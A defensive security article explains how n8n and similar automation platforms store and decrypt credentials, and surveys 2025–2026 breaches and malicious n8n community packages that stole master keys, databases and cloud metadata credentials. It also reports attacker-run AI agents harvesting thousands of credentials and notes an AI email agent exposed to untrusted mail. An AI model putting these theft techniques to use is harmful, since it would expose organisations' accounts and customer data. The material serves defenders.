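# Securing automation platforms and AI agents that hold credentials: community plugins, sandboxing and credential stores

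## How an automation platform stores and uses credentials

A workflow-automation platform, such as Zapier, Make or n8n, is software that makes other programs work together without a person in between. For example, when a customer fills in a web form, the platform can copy the answers into a sales database, send a confirmation email and post a message in the sales team's chat. Each connected service requires proof that the platform is allowed to act there, so the platform stores passwords and other secrets, often for dozens of services. The platform's security depends largely on where those secrets are stored and which code can read them.

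n8n comes from a Berlin company of the same name. The company publishes the source code, and anyone can run the software on their own server, so outsiders can examine how it handles secrets. Version numbers matter in places, because some defaults are changing. In late November 2026 n8n's *Changelog* listed 2.49.8 as the stable version, while version 3.0 was in early access according to n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes*.

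### Workflows, nodes and agents

A workflow is a sequence of automated steps, called nodes. n8n's *Key concept glossary* distinguishes trigger nodes from nodes that fetch data, make a decision or send something to an outside service. A trigger node starts a workflow when a condition is met, such as an email arriving or the clock reaching nine. An execution is one run of a workflow. An instance is one installation of n8n, with its own users, workflows, credentials and settings.

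n8n supplies many nodes itself. For services it does not cover, other people write community nodes and publish them on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers download packages. n8n inspects some of these and offers them as verified community nodes. Anything else from npm is unverified code from a public source.

Many workflows now include an AI agent, a language model that interprets a request and chooses which tools to call. In n8n those tools can be ordinary nodes or whole workflows, so the agent can act on other services using credentials from the same instance.

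### API keys, OAuth tokens and environment variables

A credential is any secret that lets software act on another service. The simplest kinds are a username with a password, and an API key. An API key is a long string that a service issues to an account holder, and software sends it with its requests. Anyone who copies an API key can generally use it until the owner withdraws it. Some services let the owner limit a key to certain data or actions, which n8n recommends on its security page.

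With OAuth, the user signs in at the service itself and approves a list of permissions. The service then issues tokens to the platform, which never sees the password. An access token is short-lived, often lasting about an hour. When it expires, the platform uses a longer-lived secret, called a refresh token, to get a new one without involving the user. n8n recommends OAuth wherever a service offers it, because the permissions are narrower and most services let the user revoke them at any time.

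Using OAuth is sound advice, but it still leaves a long-lived secret, the refresh token, in the platform's storage. A thief who copies that token and the application's client ID and secret can keep requesting new access tokens. To end n8n's access, the user has to revoke it at the service that granted it, because deleting the OAuth credential in n8n does not do so.

Environment variables are named settings that an operating system passes to a program when it starts. Administrators configure n8n largely through them, and some of the values are secrets, such as the password to n8n's database. Code running inside a program can normally read that program's environment variables. For many settings, n8n also accepts a file name in place of the value, so administrators can keep sensitive values in separate files.

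### One credential from form to use

A small company, invented for this example, runs one n8n instance on its own server, installed with the default settings. The instance has 24 credentials, 12 workflows, 3 community nodes and one AI agent that reads incoming customer email. An employee now wants a workflow that fetches the previous week's advertising figures from Google Ads every Monday morning.

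When a user adds a Google Ads node, n8n shows them a credential form. The package that supplies the node also defines which fields appear on the form and what they are called. For Google Ads, the fields include a developer token and the ID and secret of an OAuth application. After the user approves access at Google, n8n also stores a refresh token.

Raj and Plate (2026), in *n8mare on auth street*, traced what happens when a user saves a credential in n8n. They work for Endor Labs, which sells tools for checking open-source packages, and they were investigating malicious community nodes that attackers had published that January. n8n first checks that the required fields are filled in and correctly formatted, then encrypts the values with AES-256, a standard cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. A 256-bit key has too many possible values for anyone to try them all, so the encrypted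 values can't be read without the key.

n8n writes that block to its database. By default this is SQLite, which keeps everything in a single file at `~/.n8n/database.sqlite`, where `~` stands for the home folder of the account that runs n8n. The credentials have a table of their own, and n8n's *Understand the database* describes a second table that maps each credential to the users who may use it. Workflows and the records of past executions sit in the same database.

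The workflow itself receives only the credential's name and an ID, so people can share workflows without sharing secrets. An exported workflow file contains these names and IDs, and when n8n packages several items for another instance, it leaves out any secret that someone typed into a credential. This protects only secrets entered through the credential form, because a secret pasted straight into a node becomes part of the workflow. n8n's *Export and import* gives the example of web requests imported from the command-line tool cURL, which may include authentication headers.

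When the workflow's trigger fires, the Google Ads node requests its credential from n8n. n8n looks up the credential's ID, reads the encrypted data from the database, decrypts it with the master key and returns a JavaScript object with every field in plain text. The node then puts the token into its request to Google.

Two sets of rules decide whether a node receives a credential. Only node types with specific access rights can obtain one, according to n8n's *Node types*. Since version 2.46, released in October 2026, every workflow run also acts as a particular person and can use only the credentials that person may use. These rules are useful for controlling access among colleagues, but a node that passes both checks still receives the secret in plain text.

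This last step is hard to avoid. n8n stores its own users' login passwords as salted hashes, scrambled values that let it check a password without being able to recover it. That works because n8n only has to compare what the user typed with what it stored. But Google has to receive the actual token, so n8n must be able to recover it, even when nobody is there to type in a key. Any platform that uses stored credentials unattended faces the same constraint.

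By default, n8n does not log the credential after the run. But if a workflow prints a secret in its output, the secret can be saved in the execution data, outside the credential store, and remain there until someone deletes that record or n8n clears it automatically.

### Where the master key sits

n8n creates the master key at random on its first launch and saves it in `~/.n8n/config`. An administrator can supply a different one before that first launch through the environment variable `N8N_ENCRYPTION_KEY`, as n8n's *Set a custom encryption key* explains. A key that a person makes up is a poor substitute for a random one: GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, identified 129 internet-accessible instances running on known weak keys.

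On a default installation, the database and the key that decrypts the credentials in it are in the same folder. They are also stored together under Docker, which runs software in self-contained packages called containers and keeps n8n's files in a storage area called a volume. n8n's *Install using Docker Compose* describes a standard setup in which one volume, `n8n-data`, stores both the database and the key. This lets the instance restart or move to a new container and still read its data, but it also means that a single backup of the volume contains all 24 of the example company's credentials and the key to decrypt them. From version 3.0, Docker is the only supported way to self-host n8n, so this layout will become more common.

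n8n advises production users to replace SQLite with PostgreSQL, a database server that can run on another machine. Running it there keeps the encrypted credentials separate from the master key. But a large installation may also use queue mode, in which a main instance hands executions to several worker instances. Every worker needs the master key to decrypt credentials, so more machines hold a copy of it.

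n8n's *Rotate encryption keys* describes a second layer of encryption in newer versions, where the master key encrypts a data encryption key, which in turn encrypts the credentials. n8n stores the encrypted data encryption key in the database. Administrators can turn on the second layer in 2.x instances, and it is on by default in version 3.0. The owner can then routinely replace the data encryption key without moving to a new instance, and n8n re-encrypts each credential when someone next updates it. This extra encryption does little for the example company if someone copies the volume, because a thief with the master key and the database can decrypt the data encryption key and then the credentials.

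In the version that GitGuardian analyzed, n8n also used the master key to derive the secret that signs login tokens. Someone who had the key could therefore, in some cases, forge a login as well as decrypt credentials. n8n lets administrators set a separate random secret for signing.

### What encryption at rest protects

Encryption at rest means that data is encrypted while it sits in storage. It is sometimes described as protection against a stolen disk, which for a default n8n installation is too generous. The outcome depends on what exactly the thief obtains:

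| What an outsider obtains from the example company | Can they read the credentials? |
|---|---|
| A copy of the database file alone | No, provided the master key is random |
| The master key alone | No, they have nothing to decrypt |
| A copy of the `n8n-data` volume | Yes, all 24, on their own computer |
| The server's disk, with no disk encryption | Yes, all 24, because the volume is on it |
| The server's disk, with disk encryption and the machine switched off | No, unless they also have the disk's key |
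| The ability to run code inside n8n | Yes, on a default installation |

The first row describes a real benefit, because databases get copied. Administrators make backups, and developers load production data into test systems. An attacker might also find a flaw that exposes only the database. In all these cases, the credentials stay unreadable as long as the key is stored elsewhere.

Disk encryption protects against physical theft, which n8n's own encryption does not, and n8n's *What you can do* makes self-hosters responsible for it. But once the server has started and unlocked the disk, programs with the right file permissions can read the files as usual.

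Neither kind of encryption protects credentials from code that runs inside the platform. The n8n process has to read the database and the master key to work, and code inside that process has the same access. n8n's *Risks* states that community nodes have full access to the machine that n8n runs on. Each of the example company's 3 community nodes could in principle open the configuration file and the database and decrypt credentials that nobody assigned to it. A node doesn't need to do this for a credential that a user has selected for it, because n8n decrypts that credential and passes it to the node.

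A flaw in n8n can give an outsider similar access. GitGuardian counted 48 published vulnerabilities in n8n between January 2026 and the time of its research, several of which let attackers run code or reach files on the host. n8n's own documentation describes the same access, so there is little reason to discount what Endor Labs and GitGuardian say on this point, though both have products to sell and it is reasonable to discount their more dramatic language.

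### When the vendor holds the key

Everything so far concerns self-hosting, where the company that uses the platform also runs the server. With hosted services such as Zapier, Make and n8n's own n8n Cloud, the vendor runs the servers and holds whatever keys protect the stored credentials.

n8n says its cloud service runs on Microsoft Azure and stores each customer's credentials on an encrypted disk, in a database on a private network, with encrypted backups. Software isolates customers' instances from one another. Cloud customers cannot use the key-rotation feature because it requires direct control of the environment variables and the database.

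A hosted platform, where the vendor holds the master key, is probably a good choice for a small company without a dedicated administrator, because nobody on its staff can leave the key in an unprotected backup. But the company has to trust the vendor's employees and procedures, which it can judge mainly through documents such as the auditor's report that n8n publishes. A hosted platform is also a larger target, since a break-in at the vendor could expose many customers at once, while a stolen self-hosted key exposes one instance.

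Hosting has much less effect on what happens during an execution. n8n Cloud, like a self-hosted instance, loads credentials into the environment where the workflow runs, because Google still requires the real token. If the example company moved to n8n Cloud, its Monday workflow would still receive the credential in plain text, and its AI agent would still read email from strangers on an instance that holds the other credentials.

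## Listing what the platform holds and why attackers want it

Anyone who can run code inside the example company's n8n instance can read all 24 of its credentials. The damage they could do depends on what each credential permits, which few owners could list from memory. Owners need an inventory with one row per credential, recording the service, the permissions, the expiry date, who can use it and what harm its misuse could cause.

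### Taking the inventory

Six of the company's 24 rows might look like this:

| Credential | Permissions | Expiry | Who can use it | What misuse could cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ads, OAuth token | Read figures, edit campaigns | No fixed date | Two marketing staff; the Monday workflow | Advertising charges up to the account's limit |
| Support mailbox, OAuth token | Read and send email | No fixed date | Support staff; the AI agent | Customer correspondence, and password-reset emails from other services |
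| AI provider, API key | All models, no spending cap | None | All staff; five workflows | Charges with no upper limit |
| Sales database, password | Read and change every record | None | Sales manager; four workflows | Theft of customer data, perhaps followed by extortion |
| Cloud account, access key | Administrator | None | Owner; the nightly backup workflow | Stored files, backups of n8n, charges for servers and AI models |
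| Team chat, API key | Post in one channel | 90 days | All staff; six workflows | False messages to staff |

n8n's own records cover part of this, because the owner can match each credential's permitted users with the workflows that refer to it. If a credential appears in no workflow, the company can probably delete it. For permissions and expiry dates, the owner usually has to check the settings page of the service that issued the credential.

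The permissions column should record everything the service lets the credential do, which is often more than the workflow needs. The Monday workflow only reads advertising figures, but its token also permits changes to campaigns, so a thief could buy advertisements with the company's money. For an OAuth credential, the relevant expiry date is the refresh token's.

The list also needs rows for secrets outside the credential store, including passwords in environment variables, keys pasted straight into nodes, and the master key.

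Noting where else the company uses each secret also helps. After the October 2026 break-in at the hosting company Railway, customers who had stored keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS) there had to replace them. menow.fr's *Railway : vos clés AWS et Google Cloud nécessitent aussi des vérifications* points out that developers may use the same AWS key on their own computers or in an automated build. If they replace it in only one place, they risk breaking a service or leaving an old copy in use.

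### Estimating what a break-in would yield

Malicious code inside n8n can bypass the sharing rules, so the list of permitted users doesn't show what an attacker could reach. For planning, the company should assume that an attacker gets every row at once.

A thief who steals one credential may still reach the rest. With the cloud access key, for example, they could download the n8n backups, which contain both the database and the master key, and so obtain the other 23 credentials. The support mailbox is nearly as valuable, because many services let anyone who can read a user's email reset that user's password. These are the rows to deal with first, by narrowing the permissions or moving the backups somewhere the key does not reach.

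Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google's threat analysts and Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found intruders searching code repositories and databases for more credentials. In one case, an attacker searched a data warehouse's tables for administrator passwords.

The cost column depends mostly on spending limits set in advance. If the AI provider stops serving requests at $200 a month, a stolen key can cost the company about $200. Without a cap, the loss depends on how soon somebody notices the theft. Some providers only send a warning when the cap is reached, so the owner should check that it stops the service.

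Attackers can run up the same charges with a general cloud key, even at a company that has never used AI through its cloud account. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had AI services switched off and the attackers used stolen keys to turn them on. In *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, Shivam describes a similar case from the security company CrowdStrike. In May 2026, an attacker with a long-lived cloud key was at first blocked from the AI models, then raised the account's permissions and completed the steps needed for access. The attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's rate limits took effect.

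### Stolen OAuth tokens: Salesloft Drift and Context.ai

An attacker who steals an OAuth token can access the account without the password or the second factor that many services also require, such as a code from the user's phone, because the user completed those checks before the service issued the token. Help Net Security describes a group that ran a fake sign-up page for AI users and tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained an active access token.

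A platform that holds tokens for many customers is therefore an attractive target, as the Salesloft breach of August 2025 showed. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, offers an AI chat agent called Drift that customers can connect to other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep their sales and customer records. Between August 8 and August 18, attackers used stolen OAuth credentials from these connections to copy data out of customers' Salesforce accounts. Help Net Security's *Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud among the affected by Salesloft breach* (2025) reports that more than 700 companies were affected, several of them security firms. The attackers also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

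The attackers used valid tokens for an application that the customers had approved, so they did not need anyone's Salesforce password. Google's analysts concluded that the attackers were mainly searching the records for AWS keys, passwords, and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. In at least one case, the attackers then tried to access Amazon storage areas whose names they had probably found in Salesforce. At the start of September, Salesloft had not yet explained how the attackers got the tokens.

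The records were also useful for extortion. Krebs on Security's *ShinyHunters Wage Broad Corporate Extortion Spree* (2025) reported that in October of that year, a criminal group already threatening to publish other companies' Salesforce data said it would soon extort hundreds more organizations that had lost data in August.

The April 2026 breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, also began with an AI tool, but this time the connection belonged to one employee. In its security bulletin, Vercel (2026) traced the attack to Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool the employee used. The tool connected to Google Workspace through OAuth, and attackers who had compromised that connection used it to take over the employee's Google account. From there they got into the employee's Vercel account, moved through Vercel's internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables.

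Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value afterward. The company reported theft only of variables that were not marked this way. It did not explain in detail how access to the AI tool led to control of a Google account. It warned that the same compromise might affect hundreds of Context.ai's users at many organizations.

Vercel's customers had no dealings with Context.ai, so an inventory of their own credentials would not have included it. The owner of an n8n instance can at least check which outside tools have access to the administrators' email accounts. If an administrator signs in to n8n with a Google account, or receives n8n's password-reset emails there, a tool with broad access to that account is a possible way into the instance.

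Companies can expose themselves in this way without handing over a token. An AWS customer can create a role, which is a set of permissions that another company's AWS account may take on. Many customers of Qubole, a data-processing service, had done this so that Qubole could work in their accounts. *Trusted by Default*, by Morrow, Johnstone and Read (2026) of the Google-owned cloud-security company Wiz, describes an attacker who used credentials from Qubole's account between October 14 and October 26, 2026 to enter several customers' AWS environments, collect secrets and read stored data. An inventory should include these trust relationships, even though n8n holds no secret for them.

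In both the Drift and the Qubole attacks, the victims' systems received requests from a partner they already trusted. An attacker inside the victim's own network is even harder to detect. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes a break-in in which AI agents harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents ran on the victim's cloud infrastructure, so their traffic came from the victim's own addresses and looked legitimate. Someone who controlled the example company's n8n server would have the same advantage, because Google and the other services regularly receive requests from that server's address.

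### The market for AI keys

A key to an AI model is easier to turn into money than the customer records that Drift's attackers had to search for something valuable. LLMjacking is the use of someone else's access to AI models at their expense. Google's analysts found that one group now steals the access and another resells it.

One reseller, Jet Night, offers unlimited use of what are supposedly the most advanced models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's analysts believe the service can only make a profit at that price by using stolen keys. Mandiant saw bills of up to $1 million before victims shut the attackers out, and in some cases charges of more than $100,000 in a single day.

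Besides resellers, likely buyers of stolen access include people who want to distill a commercial model, which means training another model on its answers to large numbers of questions. Stolen access is attractive for this because it takes so many calls, and several of the companies attacked in October 2026 suspected that distillation was the purpose.

Wiz tracked two keys stolen in a break-in at a platform that stored them. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) reports that someone tested each key with a single request within 30 minutes of the theft. For the next few days the keys carried only 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently to check that they still worked. On the fourth day the attacker began using the first key heavily, making about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, of which about 90% succeeded. The second key was restricted, but seven days after the theft someone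 used it to make about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

The first key's permissions made the misuse easier because they allowed requests to AWS's AI service in any region. The attacker could spread calls across regions, and rate limits blocked only about 6% of them. If the company used models in only one region, limiting the key to that region would probably have slowed the attacker down.

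The number of calls does not reliably predict the bill. Wiz estimated the usage on the two keys at more than $100,000 at list prices, or roughly 6 cents per successful call. One thief who supplied Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, close to $2 per call. Prices differ widely between models, and long requests cost more than short ones, so a spending limit protects better than a limit on the number of requests.

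These thieves lacked the disguise that Drift's attackers had, because their test calls came from a home internet address, while the real owners' calls had come from the platform's servers. A company that records where its keys are normally used could have noticed the difference days before the heavy use began. An unfamiliar address is only a reason to investigate, though, because on some platforms many customers' services share the same outgoing addresses.

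### Railway, October 2026

Railway is a hosting company that builds applications from developers' code and runs them on its own servers. Customers store their applications' keys and passwords as environment variables, which Railway encrypts. When an application needs them, Railway decrypts them without a person present, as n8n does with the credentials it stores.

*Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) is Railway's own account of the attack. Railway built several customers' applications on one virtual machine and relied on isolation to keep each build away from other files. At 07:28 UTC on October 20, the attacker exploited an unknown flaw in that isolation and read some files on the machine itself. One file contained a credential that the build servers used to log in to other internal systems.

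Railway had intended this credential only for completing builds, such as by uploading the finished result. The attacker tried it in various places without success until Temporal, the software Railway used to schedule build tasks, accepted it as coming from a trusted client. There the attacker read the stored histories of 353 builds (iTnews, *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*), which included secrets that customers' builds had used. One of the builds was for Railway's own support website, which led the attacker to a copy of Railway's source code.

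An alert reached the on-call engineer at 13:58, six and a half hours after the first exploit. Railway stopped all builds at 17:03 and replaced the stolen credential at 17:28. Its engineers then let customers build again because they believed they had closed the route and did not know that the attacker had the source code.

After obtaining the code, the attacker found a second weakness, a misconfigured trust relationship in the system that deploys Railway's software. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that the attacker then obtained temporary cloud credentials, followed by access to the production database, where Railway kept its customers' encrypted variables. The attacker also reached a machine that held a credential able to decrypt them, so the encryption no longer protected the customers. Railway shut the attacker out at 09:24 on October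 21, about 26 hours after the first exploit.

Railway estimates that the attacker decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000, but has not confirmed that the attacker took secrets from all of them. The attacker also took tokens for linked accounts, including GitHub, from 1,852 users. Inc. Russia reports that Railway found no evidence that the attacker had downloaded customers' code repositories or entered their databases.

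Railway's database logs are the best evidence of what the attacker wanted. The attacker's queries selected variables whose names matched those of AI provider keys, and favored customers with many stored variables. There were also some attempts to access cloud platforms, databases and payment systems. Railway estimates the unauthorized AI use at about $740,000. It believes the attacker meant to sell the keys for distillation, but has not established who ran the resale services.

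Refunds to victims depended on the AI provider. Amazon and Google began refunds under their fraud policies, while OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, kept to its no-refund terms. Railway said it would cover whatever the providers did not. A company filling in the cost column of its inventory should check its own providers' terms, because another platform may not cover unrefunded charges.

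Few workspaces were affected, but on the first day Railway could not yet say whose variables the attacker had read. *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026), a notice published on October 21, therefore told every Railway user to replace every stored secret immediately. Railway also asked AI providers to revoke keys without waiting for customers. Users with an up-to-date inventory could start replacing their secrets right away, while others first had to work out what they had stored.

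The attacker's use of names would also work against n8n. Workflows store the names of their credentials unencrypted, so a thief with the example company's database could see which credential was the AI key before decrypting anything. Disguising the names would not help much, because the node that uses a credential usually reveals which service it is for.

### "Black October" and Trigger.dev

Railway was one of many. On October 30, Read and McCarthy counted nine platforms for AI developers that had disclosed break-ins that month, and called the wave "Black October". The list grew to 14 in the first days of November and then to 15. On November 23, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) wrote in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* that companies had disclosed twenty more related incidents since the original nine. That would make 29, but Wiz gives no total and does not say that all twenty victims were platforms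 of the same kind.

In the public reports, the attackers all targeted stored environment variables, especially those with AI keys. Wiz, which sells protection against such attacks, decides which incidents count as related. Its researchers found no flaw common to all the attacks and too little evidence to blame a single group. Several victims traced the break-in to stolen credentials, and the terminal maker Warp suspected an outside supplier. The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026) reports that the attacker got into Chainstack, which runs infrastructure for blockchains, through a test system that still had its default administrator password.

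Some people also use "Black October" for a general rise in hacking that month, but the evidence for that is more mixed. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* describes a Reuters survey of 16 companies that respond to or insure against break-ins, most of which reported dramatic increases. But ITPro's *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI* reports that Sophos said its number of incidents was flat and that Huntress also saw no rise. The evidence for the attacks on developer platforms does not depend on this wider claim, because the victims disclosed those attacks themselves.

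Most of the companies on Wiz's list are not automation platforms. Railway, Northflank and Zeabur are hosting companies, as is Vercel, which was breached earlier. Fireworks AI and Lightning AI provide computing for AI models. Others, such as OpenCode, make tools for programmers. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that OpenCode's console held users' keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Drift and Context.ai's tool were AI applications that customers had connected to their own accounts.

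The closest match to n8n is Trigger.dev, a platform where developers run scheduled tasks, multi-step workflows and AI agents. Its website has a page comparing the two. On November 1, Allam (2026), the company's chief technology officer, announced in *Security Disclosure* that an attacker had gained access to the environment variables of some customer organizations. Allam said the company had blocked the exploit and emailed the owners of the affected accounts. The notice confirms that attackers have reached secrets on a platform of this kind, but it gives neither the number of customers affected nor the cause, so it offers little help in preventing a repeat.

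Railway's report is more useful for designing a platform, even though Railway is a host. Its systems had to decrypt customers' secrets unattended, and the attackers succeeded by reaching a machine that could do so. This would take fewer steps on a default n8n installation, because the master key is in the same folder as the database. The attackers also preferred customers with many stored secrets, which should worry anyone who runs an automation platform, since people use these platforms to connect many services.

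Breaches on this scale could happen at n8n Cloud but not on a self-hosted instance. A self-hosted instance also doesn't run strangers' builds on its server, so Railway's attacker would have needed another way in, such as a community node the owner had chosen to install.

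## What a community node can reach when nothing isolates it

n8n loads community nodes into its own running program. That program runs on Node.js, software for running JavaScript outside a web browser, and a package from a stranger has the same powers there as the code n8n wrote. The operating system grants permissions to the whole process, meaning one running program, and cannot tell which package inside it asked to open a file. Every community node can therefore do whatever n8n can do on the server. On its page about the risks of community nodes, n8n warns that they "can do anything, including malicious actions".

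A community node's package can run code before anyone adds the node to a workflow. npm lets package authors include a script that runs during installation. According to n8n's *Nodes*, n8n also loads installed community nodes at startup by default. Some of a package's code can run as soon as n8n loads it, so a forgotten node that appears in none of the example company's 12 workflows could still run code every time n8n restarts.

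### What the n8n process can reach

Environment variables are the easiest to take because a node can read them without opening a file. On some servers they include the master key. Moving a value into a separate file keeps it out of the environment variables, but a community node can still read it because n8n has to be able to read that file.

A community node can also open any file that n8n's account on the server can open, including everything in the `.n8n` folder. Docker narrows this somewhat. A program in a container can normally read only the files in that container and in the volumes attached to it, so a community node could not read files elsewhere on the server, such as the company's accounting files. But it could still read the database and the key, because they are in `n8n-data`, one of the attached volumes.

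Some attackers also try to break out of the container. OffSeq's *Malicious code in n8n-nodes-api-finder (npm)* describes a July 2026 package that tried to escape Docker and exposed credentials for Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage containers.

A community node can send data to any address the server can connect to. It can also contact internal systems that accept connections from the n8n server but refuse them from outside. Even if the example company moved its database to a PostgreSQL server on another machine, code inside n8n could log in there with n8n's password.

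Machines rented from a cloud provider often have one more source of credentials. An owner can assign permissions to the machine itself, for example to write backups to the provider's storage. Programs on the machine then request temporary credentials from the metadata endpoint, an internal address that is usually 169.254.169.254. This is generally safer than keeping a long-lived cloud key in n8n, because the credentials expire within hours. But any program on the machine can use the endpoint, so a malicious node can request new credentials for as long as it runs. These credentials don't appear in n8n's list, so the owner has to add the machine's permissions to the inventory separately.

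Finally, a node receives the data that the previous node passes on. In the example company's support workflow, that could be the full text of customers' emails. A node can also change what it passes on, so one that handles invoices could replace a bank account number before the next step sends a payment. A node can reach data from other workflows too, because n8n keeps the saved data from past executions in the same database as the credentials.

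### One credential or all 24

There are two ways for a malicious node to steal credentials, and they differ greatly in how much the thief gets.

A node can steal a credential that a user attaches to it. Suppose the employee building the Monday workflow picks a malicious Google Ads node instead of n8n's own and selects the company's Google Ads credential. When the workflow runs, the node passes n8n's access checks and receives the decrypted credential, just as a legitimate node would. The attacker then has that one credential out of the company's 24.

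A malicious node can instead bypass n8n's credential system and take the master key and the database. This works even if nobody attaches a credential to the node or uses it in a workflow, and n8n's access rules don't apply because the code doesn't request anything from n8n. On a default installation, the attacker gets all 24 credentials.

If someone steals a credential attached to the node, narrow permissions reduce the damage. They help less if the thief takes the whole store, which holds every other credential. n8n offers no way to change the master key on an existing database, so a thief who keeps the key can also decrypt any later copy of the database.

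The same package can do both because it runs with the same privileges either way. If an owner finds a malicious node that appears to steal only the attached credential, they can't rule out that another version took everything.

### The false Google Ads node of January 2026

The first campaign aimed specifically at n8n stole attached credentials. Raj and Plate examined one of its packages in detail, `n8n-nodes-hfgjf-irtuinvcm-lasdqewriit`. Despite its name, the package appeared in n8n's editor as a Google Ads node that users could not tell from a built-in one.

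Its credential form had the usual Google Ads fields and a license key field, probably to explain why the node would contact a license server.

When the workflow ran, the node obtained its credential from n8n in the normal way and sent every field, including the refresh token, to the attacker's server. It also sent the name of the machine running n8n and the hardware address of its network card. The server's address resembled that of an n8n license checker, so at a glance the traffic would have looked like a routine license check in the network log.

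Raj and Plate could follow all this because the attacker, who had scrambled the code, accidentally published the files needed to unscramble it. They list eight more malicious packages but don't describe how each one worked, so it is unclear whether all nine stole credentials in the same way.

Press reports often mention eight packages, while Endor Labs' current list has nine. The Hacker News named eight and pointed to four others, published by some of the same npm accounts, that had a still unclear purpose. Endor Labs then confirmed that one of the four, with a name ending in "official", belonged to the campaign, and found the other three harmless. An automated scanner had found no security issues in the malicious package and had flagged one of the harmless ones because of a component with a history of malware.

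The nine packages, with the download figures from both sources, are:

| Package | Versions listed | Weekly downloads, Raj and Plate | Total downloads, The Hacker News |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n8n-nodes-hfgjf-irtuinvcm-lasdqewriit` | 14 | 3,498 | 4,241 |
| `n8n-nodes-gg-udhasudsh-hgjkhg-official` | 26 | 3,150 | 2,863 |
| `n8n-nodes-ggdv-hdfvcnnje-uyrokvbkl` | 16 | 1,557 | 1,657 |
| `n8n-nodes-vbmkajdsa-uehfitvv-ueqjhhhksdlkkmz` | 5 | 450 | 1,493 |
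| `n8n-nodes-performance-metrics` | 5 | 96 | 752 |
| `n8n-nodes-gasdhgfuy-rejerw-ytjsadx` | 77 | 80 | 8,385 |
| `n8n-nodes-danev` | 17 | Unknown | 5,525 |
| `n8n-nodes-rooyai-model` | 10 | Unknown | 1,731 |
| `n8n-nodes-zalo-vietts` | 3.0.1 and later | Unknown | 4,241 |

The downloads total about 31,000, but the number of victims could be far smaller. npm counts a download each time it sends out the package file, including to services that copy the whole registry and scanners that inspect new uploads. Both tend to download each new version. The package with the most downloads has 77 versions, an average of about 109 downloads per version, and automated systems alone could account for most of those.

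A victim also had to install the package in n8n, fill in the form with working credentials and run the workflow. Neither source names anyone who did. Raj and Plate cite an estimate by the data-security company Cyera that more than 100,000 n8n servers were exposed to a different flaw, but say they don't know how many of those servers use community nodes.

The figures are also rough. The "official" package has more weekly downloads than total downloads, presumably because the sources checked on different days. Two packages have identical totals, which could be a copying error.

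npm has since taken down most of these packages, but that does not remove them from servers where someone had already installed them. An owner can compare the table with the instance's list of community nodes.

### Malicious packages since January

OSV, a public database of malicious open-source packages, added another n8n package with a long random name on January 27, two weeks after Endor Labs last updated its list. OSV's *MAL-2026-540* (2026) does not describe what the package did, so only its name suggests a link to the earlier campaign.

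OSV's *MAL-2026-7018* (2026) describes `n8n-nodes-barcode-generator`, a package that appeared in July and targeted the whole credential store. It claimed to make barcodes. The malicious code was in the file that defines the node's credential form, and ran as soon as n8n loaded that file. It read n8n's configuration file, which normally contains the master key, along with several environment variables and the first 2 megabytes of the database. It sent all of this to a public web service where anyone can set up an address to collect incoming data. If the transfer failed, the code ignored the error, so the user would have noticed nothing.

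OSV concludes that the thief could decrypt every credential on the instance, which is the worst case for this package. The code looked for the database file where n8n's Docker image keeps it, so an instance that used PostgreSQL would have lost the master key but not the encrypted credentials. The 2-megabyte limit could also have protected some credentials, because workflows and execution records are stored in the same file and can make it much larger. If the example company had installed this node, it could not safely assume that any of its 24 credentials were still secret.

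Another package, `n8n-nodes-security-test-poc`, recorded in June, targeted cloud credentials. OSV's *MAL-2026-6071* (2026) reports that it requested the machine's credentials from the AWS metadata endpoint and collected every environment variable with an AWS-related name. The package tried both versions of the endpoint. The newer version requires an extra step that stops many attacks that trick a server into making a request, but code already running on the machine can complete that step.

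This node put the stolen credentials into the workflow's output instead of sending them to an outside server. n8n often saves that output, so anyone with access to the execution record could have read the credentials. This could have let someone who could only install nodes and run workflows in n8n gain access to the company's AWS account.

The author presented the package as a proof of concept, but anyone who downloaded it would also receive what looked like a working login token for another organization's n8n instance. OSV lists the package as malicious, regardless of the author's intent.

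Several other records look like tests or exercises. Corgea's *Malicious code in n8n-nodes-pwn (npm)* describes a package that read n8n's database and configuration file and gave someone remote control of the server. But it sent the results to an address that only works inside a private network, and it searched for files called "flag", the usual prize in hacking competitions. Even the barcode package might have been a test, since comments in its code labeled the part that sent the data out. These packages show what a community node can do, but counting them would exaggerate how many criminals are attacking n8n.

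Some malicious nodes are built for purposes other than stealing credentials. OSV's *MAL-2026-13858* (2026) describes an August package that downloaded two other tools when someone installed it and also when a program loaded it. One file was called `mhddos`, the name of a well-known program for flooding websites with traffic, so the attacker may have wanted the server mainly for its internet connection.

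The newest n8n package in these records dates from September 25. OffSeq's *Malicious code in n8n-nodes-moonlet-helpers (npm)* (2026) describes a supposed set of helper nodes that contained no working node. Its installation script downloaded a program and started it in the background, where it kept running after installation finished. The attacker could change that program at any time, so no one can tell from the package what a particular victim's server ran. An administrator can set npm to skip installation scripts, which would have stopped this package but not the barcode generator, whose malicious code ran only when n8n loaded it.

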